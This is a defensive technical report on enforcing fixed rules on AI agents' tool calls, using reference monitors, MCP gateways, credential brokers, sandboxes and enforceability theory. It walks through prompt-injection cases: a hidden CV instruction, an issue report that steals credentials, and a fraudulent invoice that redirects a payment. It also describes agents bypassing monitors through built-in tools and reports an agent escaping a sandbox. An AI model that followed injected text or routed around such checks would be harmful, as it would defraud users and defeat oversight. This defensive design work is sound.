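# Enforcing Fixed Rules on AI Agents' Tool Calls: Capability Tokens, Budgets, Taint Tracking and Audit Logs

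## What it means to check an agent's actions outside the model

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that send an email, pay an invoice or edit a file. The model picks each action based on what it has read so far. To enforce fixed rules, a developer puts an ordinary program, called the monitor, between the model and the tools. The monitor applies a set of written rules, called the policy, to allow or refuse every request before anything happens.

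Most of the ideas behind monitors date from the 1970s, when engineers had to protect computers that many people shared. These ideas have a new use with agents, because anyone who can get text into the model's input may be able to influence what it does next.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the software around OpenAI's coding agent Codex acts on that text. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a shell command and the folder to run it in. The software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final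 answer, and a single turn may contain hundreds of calls.

The model never accesses a file or a bank account directly. It sends a request, and another program can intervene before the request is carried out. The methods in the rest of this report all depend on that chance to intervene.

The loop also has a weakness, because whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, such as "system" or "user", to indicate how much weight its content should have, but the model can still follow instructions in lower-priority content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions in text it was given as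 data, such as an email, web page or file. For example, a job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and a model that screens CVs may comply.

Programmers solved a similar problem in databases with parameterised queries, which prevent the database engine from interpreting data, such as a customer's name, as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to instructions or by marking untrusted passages. Filters for known phrases are less effective because an attacker can always reword the attack.

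The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent is able to do. Many agents hold standing credentials, which are passwords or keys that stay valid for a whole session, whatever the task. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a case in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent issue reports on a software project. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent runs with the developer's privileges, so each step is an ordinary local action, and the logs show only legitimate-looking calls.

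In *AGENTCAP*, a design for an authorisation layer, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) attribute the problem to combining two decisions that security engineers normally keep separate, choosing an action and determining whether it is allowed. If the agent already holds the authority to act, an attacker only needs to influence its choice, because there is no further check to defeat.

### The invoice assistant

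In this invented example, a small firm has an assistant that reads supplier emails and pays invoices. The firm's bookkeeper keeps a list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. The firm wants to pay at most €1,000 per supplier per day and at most €3,000 per day in total. In the first version, the firm writes these rules into the prompt and gives the assistant the firm's login for the payment service.

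An attacker has got into the mailbox of a paper merchant, one of the approved suppliers. The attacker replies to a genuine order with an invoice for €940 and adds a paragraph that gives a new account number and says that the merchant has changed banks, the firm's records are already up to date, and payment is due today. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The assistant calls the tool that reads the inbox. The software appends the email, new account number included, to the prompt.
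2. The model proposes a payment of €940 to the paper merchant, with the new account number as the destination.
3. The software runs the call. The request is well formed and the login is valid, so the payment service sends the money.
4. The confirmation goes back into the prompt, and the assistant reports to the bookkeeper that it has paid the paper merchant's invoice.

Nobody broke into the firm's systems. The sender's address was real, the supplier was approved and the amount was under both limits. The payment did break one of the firm's rules, because the account was not the one on the bookkeeper's list. But that rule was only a sentence in the prompt, so the model could follow the attacker's paragraph instead.

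### The confused deputy

This pattern is called the confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in a file in its system directory, and the operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data were lost.

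Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write output files in the system directory, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler for every new sensitive file. He traces the underlying fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system's operators, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no such capability to give.

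In the invoice attack, the assistant is the deputy. The authority to pay comes from the firm, the destination comes from the email, and the payment service receives both in a single request. Under Hardy's scheme, the assistant would hold a permission to pay the paper merchant's account on record. The attacker could still put another account number in an email, but that would not give the assistant permission to pay it.

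Unlike a language model, Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so once it had separate capabilities, a programmer could make it use the right one every time. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a confused model can do, using deterministic safeguards that contain no language model. For a system that calls tools, he says the possible damage is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. That damage is large for the first version of the invoice assistant, because its login works for any account and any amount.

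### The monitor and its three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic account of such a safeguard. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine, but the study addressed malicious users who already had legitimate access and could run programs. An agent under prompt injection is a fairly close parallel, because the hostile influence arrives inside a process that the firm has authorised.

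Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. One can picture the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. The invoice assistant's row would let it read the inbox and the supplier list and execute the payment tool. This is too coarse for an agent, because the fraudulent payment is also an "execute" on the payment tool, so the matrix would allow it. A monitor for tool calls has to examine the arguments of each call, and often earlier calls as well.

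The study set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea, and they carry over to agents with little change.

The monitor must always be in the path. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* named this property complete mediation and described some of its requirements. The checks have to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. If the invoice assistant also has a web browser logged in to the firm's bank, monitoring only the payment tool achieves very little, because the assistant could make payments through the browser.

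No one subject to the monitor should be able to alter it. For an agent, this includes the data the rules rely on. Suppose the assistant also has a tool for updating supplier records. The attacker's email can then lead to two calls, one that adds the new account number to the approved list and one that pays that account. The monitor correctly checks the payment against the list, but allows it because the first call has corrupted the list.

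The check must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that normal use does not reveal an error that opens an unwanted path, because normal users do not try improper paths, so reviewers have to find it by methods such as reading the code line by line. A few comparisons of account numbers and payment amounts easily meet this standard, but a second language model that judges the first one's calls does not.

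Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, running on a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so some memory accesses went unchecked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

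Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a system list what it permits and refuse everything else by default. If the firm's bookkeeper forgets to add a new supplier to an approved list, the monitor refuses a legitimate payment and somebody complains the same week. If the firm relied on a list of known fraudulent accounts instead, the attacker's new account would not be on it, and the omission might go unnoticed for months. The same reasoning supports failing closed, which means refusing whenever a check errors, times out or lacks information.

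A monitor of this kind is deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same decision given the same call, policy and recorded state. Identical calls can get different decisions if the state changes. For example, with a cap of €1,000 per supplier, the monitor allows two payments of €400 to the paper merchant but refuses an identical third, because the recorded total is then €800 and another payment would exceed the cap.

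Even a monitor that meets all these requirements depends on other parts of the system. Everything that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold is called the trusted base. Anderson's design assumed that the system correctly identified its users, that communications were protected and that the hardware worked. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao likewise have to trust their policy engine, their cryptographic keys and the software that intercepts the calls, and they concede that no part of their system can make up for a policy that trusts the wrong source.

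### Which mechanisms stop the payment

Monitors for agents draw on four mechanisms. Set against the €940 payment to the attacker's account, they perform quite differently.

| Mechanism | What it contributes | The €940 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability token | It gives the agent an unforgeable, expiring permission for a particular action on a particular resource. | Refused if the token is tied to the account on the supplier list; allowed if it covers payments in general |
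| Budget | It caps what the agent may spend or consume. | Allowed, as it is under both caps |
| Label | It marks data with how far their source is trusted, and the mark travels with the data. | Refused if the policy bars destinations known only from an email |
| Audit log | It keeps a record of calls and decisions in which later edits show. | Allowed, and recorded |

The token's expiry doesn't stop the fraudulent call, which comes seconds after the assistant reads the email. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao argue more generally that time limits and rate limits cannot distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call when both fall within the limits. In one of their controlled scenarios, a baseline with only lifetimes and budgets let eight calls through before its budget ran out, while the full system completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The budget does limit the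 loss to €1,000 a day if an attacker controls one supplier's mailbox, and to €3,000 a day if the attacker controls several.

*AGENTCAP* uses a rule similar to the label rule. In its example, a planted transaction record tells the agent to send money to an attacker. Payment is one of the purposes the policy permits, but the system rejects the call because the recipient appears only in untrusted content. If the user had named the same recipient in the task, the payment could have gone ahead. David C quotes a coarser rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. This rule is safe and easy to state, but it would stop an invoice assistant from paying anything once it had opened a supplier's email. Labels on individual arguments keep the assistant usable, but the firm has more rules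 to get right.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought a reliable record of a breach could sometimes substitute for preventing one, as when a stolen battle plan can be replaced with another. But a clever intruder may erase the traces. In the invoice case, even a perfect log would not recover the €940, though the bookkeeper could use it to establish which email the account number came from.

These checks are also useful when there is no attacker. Sigdel and Baral (2026) designed the permission layer in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* mainly to guard against accidents, and it applies to any caller, including a buggy script or a person at a keyboard. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites without anyone intending them.

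Accidents also change which mechanism matters. Suppose the assistant misreads €94.00 on a genuine invoice as €9,400. The €1,000 cap stops the payment, but the other checks don't. The money is going to the account on record, so a token tied to that account permits the payment and the label rule doesn't block it. The firm could hardly extend the label rule to amounts, because the amount on an honest invoice also comes from a supplier's email.

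## Placing the check where every action must pass

None of these mechanisms works on a call that never reaches the monitor, however good the rules are. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports this failure in a test of a monitor that ran on a separate machine from the agent. The test connected the monitor to two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those built-in tools, so the call bypassed the monitor.

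A developer therefore has to settle where the monitor makes its decision, and also what forces each call to wait for that decision.

### Four places to put the monitor

Where the check sits matters most when an attacker gets further than prompt injection. An injection influences which calls the model requests, but the software around the model still runs as written. In a compromised process, the attacker's code runs inside that software and can do whatever the process can. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits its user's access, often including the network, the files and any credentials in memory. If the agent has a shell, a single injected command can compromise the process.

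| Where the monitor runs | What it can check | What it misses | If an attacker controls the agent's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Calls made through the library it is attached to, along with the conversation so far | Calls that other code makes directly, such as a script started from a shell | The attacker can skip the check or remove it, and can read any key it uses |
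| In a separate process on the same machine | Calls that the agent's software sends to it | Calls that the software doesn't send | The rules survive if the operating system keeps the processes apart, but not against administrator rights |
| At a network gateway in front of the tool servers | Calls to those servers from every agent that uses the gateway | Tools on the agent's own machine, and servers that accept direct connections | The attacker can request anything, but the gateway still applies the rules to what passes through it |
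| On another host | Calls that agents on any machine send to it | The same local tools and direct connections | Even control of the agent's whole machine gives no access to the policy or the keys |

The last two rows often describe the same system, because most gateways run on another host.

An in-process monitor is the easiest kind to install. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes one that takes two lines of code. It patches the libraries that connect the agent to its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patch pauses the agent and sends the call to a separate gateway process for a decision. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with a second or more for a typical model response. But the patch that waits for the decision runs inside the agent's process, so the monitor offers no protection against calls issued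 outside the patched libraries.

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) draw a similar lesson from a year of running Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which has access to live cloud systems. If a control sits where the agent can inspect or influence it, one tool call may be enough to get around it. Running the control as a separate process on the same machine helps only if that process has its own user account and the agent's account has no permission to stop it, edit its policy or read its keys.

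In-process checks have one advantage over a gateway, which is access to more context. A gateway receives only the finished call. It can compare an account number with a list, but it can't determine whether the number came from the bookkeeper or from an email unless the agent's software tracks the source and passes it on.

### How a gateway intercepts MCP calls

A gateway needs a common format for tool calls. The usual one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the agent, and servers are the programs that offer tools. The host creates one client for each server to manage the connection. Some servers run on the same machine as the host and exchange messages with it directly, while remote servers communicate over HTTP.

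If the invoice assistant used a remote payment server, the fraudulent payment would look roughly like this, leaving out the version and client details:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: pay_invoice

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "pay_invoice",
   "arguments": {"supplier": "paper merchant",
                 "account": "ATTACKER-ACCOUNT",
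                 "amount": 940}}}
```

The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires each remote server to take requests at a single address. To insert a gateway, the firm replaces that address in the host's settings with the gateway's. The host then treats the gateway as an ordinary server.

1. The host asks for a list of tools, and the gateway returns one.
2. The model proposes the payment, and the host sends the request to the gateway.
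3. The gateway checks the tool name and the arguments against the policy.
4. If the policy allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment server and returns the result. Otherwise it returns an error, and the payment server never receives the request.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made this easier. Each request now carries everything needed to interpret it, so any copy of a server or gateway can handle it without storing session data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the protocol doesn't keep a running total of the day's payments, so a monitor that enforces a daily cap has to store one itself.

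The revision also copies the method and the tool name into the headers, the two `Mcp-` lines above the body, so that a gateway can route and authorise calls without reading the body. These headers aren't enough to protect the invoice assistant, because they are identical for an honest payment and the fraudulent one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, a server can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers. If the server doesn't do this, the gateway has to read the body.

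A compromised client could try to get past a gateway that reads only headers by naming a harmless tool in the header and the payment tool in the body. TrueFoundry explains that the specification treats a mismatch as an error for this reason. But a gateway that never reads the body relies on the server to catch the mismatch, which makes the server's check part of the trusted base.

The protocol doesn't require anyone to use a gateway. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued two months before the revision, notes that authorisation in MCP is optional and that many implementations omit authentication entirely. A payment server without authentication would accept requests from anyone on the network, not just the gateway. The guidance also describes security proxies for MCP as immature and advises caution in using them.

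### Amazon's policy gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway of this type in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The policy feature came out of preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and attach them to a gateway that uses MCP.

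AWS's *Policy Overview* gives an example in which a policy lets a user named "refund-agent" issue refunds of less than $500. A request arrives with a signed token that identifies the user and an MCP call to the refund tool for order 12345 and an amount of $450. The gateway checks four things against the policy: the user from the token, the action from the tool name, the resource (the gateway itself) and the context, which holds the call's arguments. All four match, so the gateway allows the refund. The gateway refuses a request if no policy matches it, and a single matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

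AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the check belongs outside both the agent and the tools. Checks written into each tool resist prompt injection better than rules in a prompt do, but they are hard to audit when scattered across many services. The gateway's tool list also omits any tool that the policy would always block, so the model is never shown that tool.

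The gateway checks only the traffic that goes through it, though the same post calls it a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent. A check in the payment service itself also covers a script or browser session that reaches the service by another route. If the service offers its own list of approved payees, the firm should probably use it as well, even though that means maintaining two lists.

A gateway can also be in the right place and enforce nothing. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the gateway records each decision without acting on it. Customers can apply it to a single policy, to try out a new rule on real traffic, or to the whole policy engine. When it applies to the whole engine, the gateway refuses nothing, even under policies that are individually marked as active. An auditor who reads only the policies would miss this, but the logs would show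 a refusal followed by a completed payment. The simplest test is to send a forbidden call and confirm that the tool didn't run. Policy changes take a few seconds to apply, so the tester should wait briefly after making one.

The policies can now include content filters that return a confidence score, such as a filter for violent text. Rules that depend on such a score are not deterministic in the sense used for the monitor, so an auditor should list them separately.

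### A monitor on another host

AgentCore's gateway runs on Amazon's infrastructure, while Kodathala's aiAuthZ shows how a firm might build the same separation itself. In aiAuthZ, the gateway, its policy database and its counters run on machines for which the agent has no credentials. Users sign their messages, and the gateway checks each tool call against the permissions of the last user it verified. It treats everything on the agent's side as untrusted, including the software that runs the model.

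Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. One model never attempted the dangerous call, while the weakest of the fully tested models attempted it in five of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked every attempt, but Kodathala acknowledges that this result follows directly from a policy that denies those tools to the caller.

A second experiment is closer to the invoice assistant. It used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the data an agent reads, and tested two models on 20 task-injection pairs per condition. The gateway allowed payments only to known payees, and it blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80% for both models. No attack succeeded against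 either model even without the gateway, so on this test the gateway reduced task completion with no measurable benefit.

These experiments don't show that a separate host is safer than an in-process check. Kodathala notes that any deterministic monitor with the same payee list would have refused the same seven calls, and leaves a direct comparison to future work. The case for a separate host rests on the argument about compromised processes. I/O delay is unlikely to decide between the two, because the model calls in the experiments took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds, while Kodathala cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a system that consults a registry in the cloud. The policy decision in the experiments took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which is too short to include a trip across a network.

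By default, the aiAuthZ gateway returns a verdict and leaves the agent's software to run the tool. Compromised software could ignore a refusal and run the tool anyway. An optional mode prevents this by having the gateway forward permitted calls itself.

### Who holds the credentials

Forwarding only helps if the agent can't make the same request on its own. In the first version of the invoice assistant, the agent had the firm's login. The payment service would accept that login from the gateway, the agent or a script, because it couldn't check whether a monitor had approved the request.

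The payment service rejects any request without a valid login. If only the gateway has that login, every payment the service accepts must have come through the gateway and been approved there. The service needs no changes for this to work.

aiAuthZ uses a credential broker for this. The agent refers to a secret by name, and the gateway substitutes the real value after it authorises the call. According to AWS's documentation, AgentCore's gateway can also sign in to tools for its callers, using its own role, an OAuth client (a standard way to obtain access tokens) or an API key. Stevens (2026), in *AI agent security sees Red Hat layer masked keys and sandboxes*, reports that the software company Red Hat also masks credentials from agents.

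The arrangement fails if a second copy of the credential exists. For some types of tool, AWS also lets the gateway use the caller's own credentials or pass on the caller's token. The tool may accept these directly from the caller, so the firm needs another way to block direct calls. A more ordinary problem is that old copies of the firm's login may survive in a settings file, a saved browser session or the logs of earlier prompts, so the firm should change the login when moving it to the gateway.

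### Shells, open networks and sandboxes

Kodathala ranks the credential broker as the strongest remedy for the bypass through built-in tools. But the broker can't prevent actions that don't need a credential, such as deleting the firm's invoices from a local disk. A general shell is the main danger for those actions.

A rule for the payment tool applies to a call with a supplier, an account and an amount, but a rule for a shell has to apply to a line of text that can start any program. The agent could use one call to write a script that edits the supplier list or searches the disk for passwords, then run it in the next call under a harmless name. The monitor could detect almost nothing from the second call. A firm can try to ban dangerous commands, but that means keeping a list of known bad cases, which Saltzer and Schroeder advised against.

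Unrestricted network access also lets the agent reach tool servers without going through the gateway, and send confidential data to any website by putting the data in the address it requests. A web browser combines both problems, especially if it is already signed in to a bank account.

The safest fix is to remove the general tool. If the invoice assistant has a shell only to extract text from PDF files, a tool that does just that would be enough. Coding agents usually can't work without a shell, so their developers need a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a process can access. The NSA recommends seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux and AppContainers on Windows. Seccomp restricts the requests a program can make to the operating system, and AppArmor can restrict the files it may open. The agency also recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only specific addresses and access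 methods.

Kodathala's version denies the agent access to the host's files and puts it on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway. A built-in tool that bypasses the gateway then has nothing to act on.

A sandbox forces calls onto the path where the monitor can check them, but it can't replace the monitor. It can allow or block a connection to the payment service, but it has no information about suppliers or accounts on record. Sandboxes can also fail. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) cites a July 2026 case in which AI agents under evaluation escaped from a sandbox and reached the internet.

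### Taking inventory of what the agent can do

To check whether the monitor covers everything, the firm should start from the effects the agent can have rather than from the list of tools. That list may omit built-in functions, and it never includes passwords left on the machine.

1. List every effect the agent could cause, using its tools, its built-in functions, its local MCP servers, the credentials its account can read and the network addresses it can reach.
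2. For each effect, name the component that finally carries it out, such as the payment service or the operating system.
3. From the agent's own account, send that component a harmless request that doesn't go through the monitor. The component should refuse it.
4. Send an equivalent request through the monitor, which should succeed. Without this second test, a refusal might only mean that the service was down.
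5. Close or remove every route that failed, and test again.

Suppose the firm has put a gateway in front of the payment server, but the assistant still runs in a general-purpose agent program on an office computer. A first inventory might look like this.

| Effect | Component that carries it out | Result of the direct test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay through the payment tool | Payment service | Accepts the old login, which is still in a settings file | Change the login and give the new one only to the gateway |
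| Pay through the bank's website | The bank | Accepts the bookkeeper's saved browser session | Remove the browser and end the session |
| Change a supplier's account number | File server holding the supplier list | Lets the assistant edit the list | Give the assistant read access only |
| Send an email | Mail server | Accepts the assistant's mail password | Move the password to the gateway |
| Run a program or delete a file | Operating system | Runs whatever the account may run | Replace the shell with a PDF reader in a sandbox |
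| Send data to a website | Office firewall | Allows any outgoing connection | Allow only the gateway and the model provider |

The gateway checked payments correctly, but two other routes to the firm's money were open, and a third let the assistant change the list the gateway relied on.

The assistant can cause some effects by asking a person to act. For example, it could email the bookkeeper to ask for an urgent transfer, and no gateway can make the bookkeeper refuse. The firm needs an office rule for this case, such as requiring the bookkeeper to confirm new account details by phoning a number already on file.

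An inventory also goes out of date. The NSA warns that a connected MCP server can often change what it does without users having to approve it again. It advises organisations to keep a register of agents and tools with their versions, and to scan their networks regularly for unauthorised servers. Kodathala provides a small program that reads the configuration files of common agent software and reports an error if the gateway is registered alongside overlapping built-in tools. Developers should run it with every change to their software, although it only covers configurations it can read.

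### Failing closed and what it costs

When every action has to pass the monitor, a fault in the monitor can stop them all. If the gateway can't read the supplier list, it can't confirm that an account is on it, so it has to refuse the payment. The same applies when a check takes too long or can't process its whole input. AEGIS, for instance, searches a call's arguments up to 32 levels deep and flags the call as suspicious if anything lies deeper, because an attacker could hide text there.

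A gateway that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If each decision also needs a policy database and a store of payment totals, each as reliable as the gateway and failing independently, all three work together 99.7% of the time, and the assistant is idle for about 26 hours a year. This downtime hardly matters to a firm that pays invoices within 30 days, but it matters more for an agent that repairs live computer systems, because a refusal can prolong an outage.

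Running several copies of the gateway reduces downtime, but the copies have to share their records. Kodathala warns that separate records would let an attacker replay a signed message to a copy that hadn't seen it. Operators also need to tell faults from refusals. AWS's *Errors* lists a refusal by the policy engine under code 403 and an internal fault under 500. The service also returns 403 when the caller lacks permission to use it, so operators have to read the error's name as well as its number.

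During an outage, the bookkeeper can pay urgent invoices by hand with a separate login. The firm should not give the assistant an emergency route around the gateway, because an attacker could open that route by overloading the gateway.

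## Which rules a deterministic check can enforce

Even a monitor that no action can bypass can do little more than allow or refuse the next call. Some rules a firm wants to impose can't be reduced to that choice, and identifying them before anyone writes code saves work. Four questions help separate them from the rules a monitor can enforce.

1. If the agent breaks the rule, does a finite record of its actions show it?
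2. Is the record of that one run enough, whatever the agent might have done in other circumstances?
3. Can an ordinary program establish every fact the rule mentions?
4. Can the monitor prevent the violation by refusing a call?

If all four answers are yes, the monitor can enforce the rule exactly as written. The invoice firm's wish list gives mixed results.

| Rule | Obstacle | What the firm can do |
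|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts on the supplier list | None | Enforce it exactly |
| Pay each supplier at most €1,000 a day | None | Enforce it exactly, using a running total |
| Pay every invoice eventually | No finite record shows a violation | Set a deadline |
| Pay every invoice within 30 days | Refusing a call doesn't stop the clock | Alert the bookkeeper on day 25 |
| Never let one supplier learn another's prices | The answer depends on other possible runs | Enforce a stricter rule about who may receive what |
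| Never email personal data to an unapproved address | Recognising personal data takes judgement | Block all email to such addresses, or add a fallible judge |
| Run only scripts that will never make a forbidden payment | No program can always tell in advance | Check each payment as the script makes it |

### Violations that show in a finite record

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation shows in a finite record and nothing that happens later can repair it. The daily cap is a safety property because once the assistant has paid the paper merchant €1,100 in a day, the record up to that point proves the violation. "Pay every invoice eventually" is instead a liveness property, meaning that any finite record could still go on to satisfy it. However long an invoice has waited, the assistant could still pay it tomorrow.

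Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor, such as a firewall or Anderson's reference monitor, watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. The proof relies on three limits that only safety properties satisfy. The monitor must decide from the current run alone. It can't allow a bad state that a later step might repair, because the program might stop first. And if it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

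A check that can only refuse tool calls still cannot enforce some safety properties. A 30-day payment deadline is a safety property because the record on day 31 is enough to prove a violation, but refusing calls cannot stop the deadline from passing. Schneider makes the same point about a limit on how many seconds a system may deny someone a resource.

An execution monitor can work with one bit of memory. One of Schneider's example rules forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and allows sending only in the first state. Defining "send" is harder, because the rule holds only if the definition covers every way of getting a message out. For the invoice assistant, that includes the reference line on a payment.

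Schneider also shows that requiring a call to pass several monitors enforces all of their rules, and that adding another monitor can't break a safety property the others already guarantee. The firm can therefore write the account check and the cap separately. The added monitor may still refuse harmless calls. In the extreme case, a monitor that refuses every call satisfies every safety property that an idle agent would.

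### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors can only let a program continue or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a stronger kind, the edit automaton, which can also suppress actions and insert its own. They judged monitors by soundness, which means that everything that takes effect obeys the rule, and transparency, which means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

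In their example, a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, so a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce it. An edit automaton can, because it queues the program's actions instead of carrying them out, then releases the whole queue when the audit action arrives. If the audit never comes, no action takes effect, which also obeys the rule. Databases use a similar method to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

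Holding back actions until they together comply with the rule works when the run keeps returning to a point where all actions so far comply. It fails if the rule is that a program must eventually close every resource it opens, and the program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one. Such a program may obey the rule over an endless run, but some resource is always open, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever.

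Agents run into a more basic limit, which Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and decide later whether to allow it if the agent needs the reply to continue. The same applies to a payment if the agent's next step depends on the bank's response. Edits to a private copy of a file are easier to handle, because the monitor can keep the copy separate and publish it later.

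### What a gate in front of a tool call can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers irreversible actions. Ray's "gate" is a computable function that determines, before an action takes effect, whether to allow it, block it or substitute another. Its inputs are the record of actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and scores for any facts that need a judge. A blocked action has no outside effect and doesn't enter the record.

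Theorem 1 covers the ideal case, in which the gate receives correct yes-or-no answers instead of scores. Provided at least one run satisfies the rule, a deterministic gate can enforce the rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's kind of program can recognise which finite records are still good. Transparency here has a strict meaning, that the gate may not block or alter any action in a run that obeys the rule.

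One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the program that recognises good records alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would turn a good record bad. The record therefore stays good, and the gate never blocks an action in a run that obeys the rule.

Conversely, a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforced a rule that is not a safety property. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though each finite part of it, counted from the start, is also the start of a run that follows the rule. At every step the gate has the same information in both cases, so it must allow the step or it would interfere with the run that follows the rule. It therefore allows every step of the run that breaks the rule, which contradicts the assumption. The gate also provides the recogniser for the second condition, since a finite record is good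 if the gate allows every action in it.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A transparent gate has to allow a payment that the agent will later confirm. But the agent might never confirm it, and the gate can't distinguish the two cases at the moment of payment. By the time the difference matters, the money has gone. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can wait. Substituting another action doesn't help.

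Sometimes the firm can reverse the order and require confirmation before payment. "No payment before the bookkeeper confirms it" is a safety property, and the gate only has to check the record for the confirmation. This doesn't work if the confirmation is the supplier's receipt, which can't exist before the payment.

The second condition in Theorem 1 concerns memory. Ray's gates have a fixed set of states, a few stored values and a counter for each key, such as one total for each supplier and day. This is enough to enforce a cumulative cap, as long as a trusted clock supplies the day.

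A policy is harder to analyse in advance when its counters can do more. Ray proves that if a rule language has two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a policy will ever refuse anything. The question is decidable if counters only go up, guards compare them only with fixed numbers, and each per-key rule reads only its own key's data. Caps and revocation fit within these restrictions, but a running total that goes down with refunds does not. A monitor could still check each call against a cap that accounts for refunds, but the firm might no longer be able to check the policy for mistakes automatically.

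### Facts a program can read and judgements it can't

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies. It must never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list. It must keep the total sent to any recipient in a day below a cap. It must send nothing after the user revokes its access.

All three rules are safety properties. The cap and the revocation rule depend only on amounts, recipients, dates and a recorded event, all of which a program can read. But no field in the tool call shows whether the text contains personal data, which the third rule depends on. A program can search for patterns such as account numbers, but it would miss the personal data in "the bookkeeper is off sick again". Theorem 1 applies to this rule only if something else correctly judges every text, and the available judges make mistakes.

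The firm can avoid the judgement by enforcing a stricter rule that blocks all email to unapproved addresses, whatever it contains. This guarantees compliance with the original rule, but it also blocks harmless messages. The firm might accept this for an assistant that mostly writes to known suppliers.

Whether a rule needs a judge often depends on its wording. "Don't pay suspicious invoices" needs one to decide which invoices are suspicious. Software can enforce "Don't pay an invoice unless its order number matches an open order" by looking the number up in a database, although this rule would let through a fraudulent invoice that quoted a real order number.

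### Why one run can't settle confidentiality

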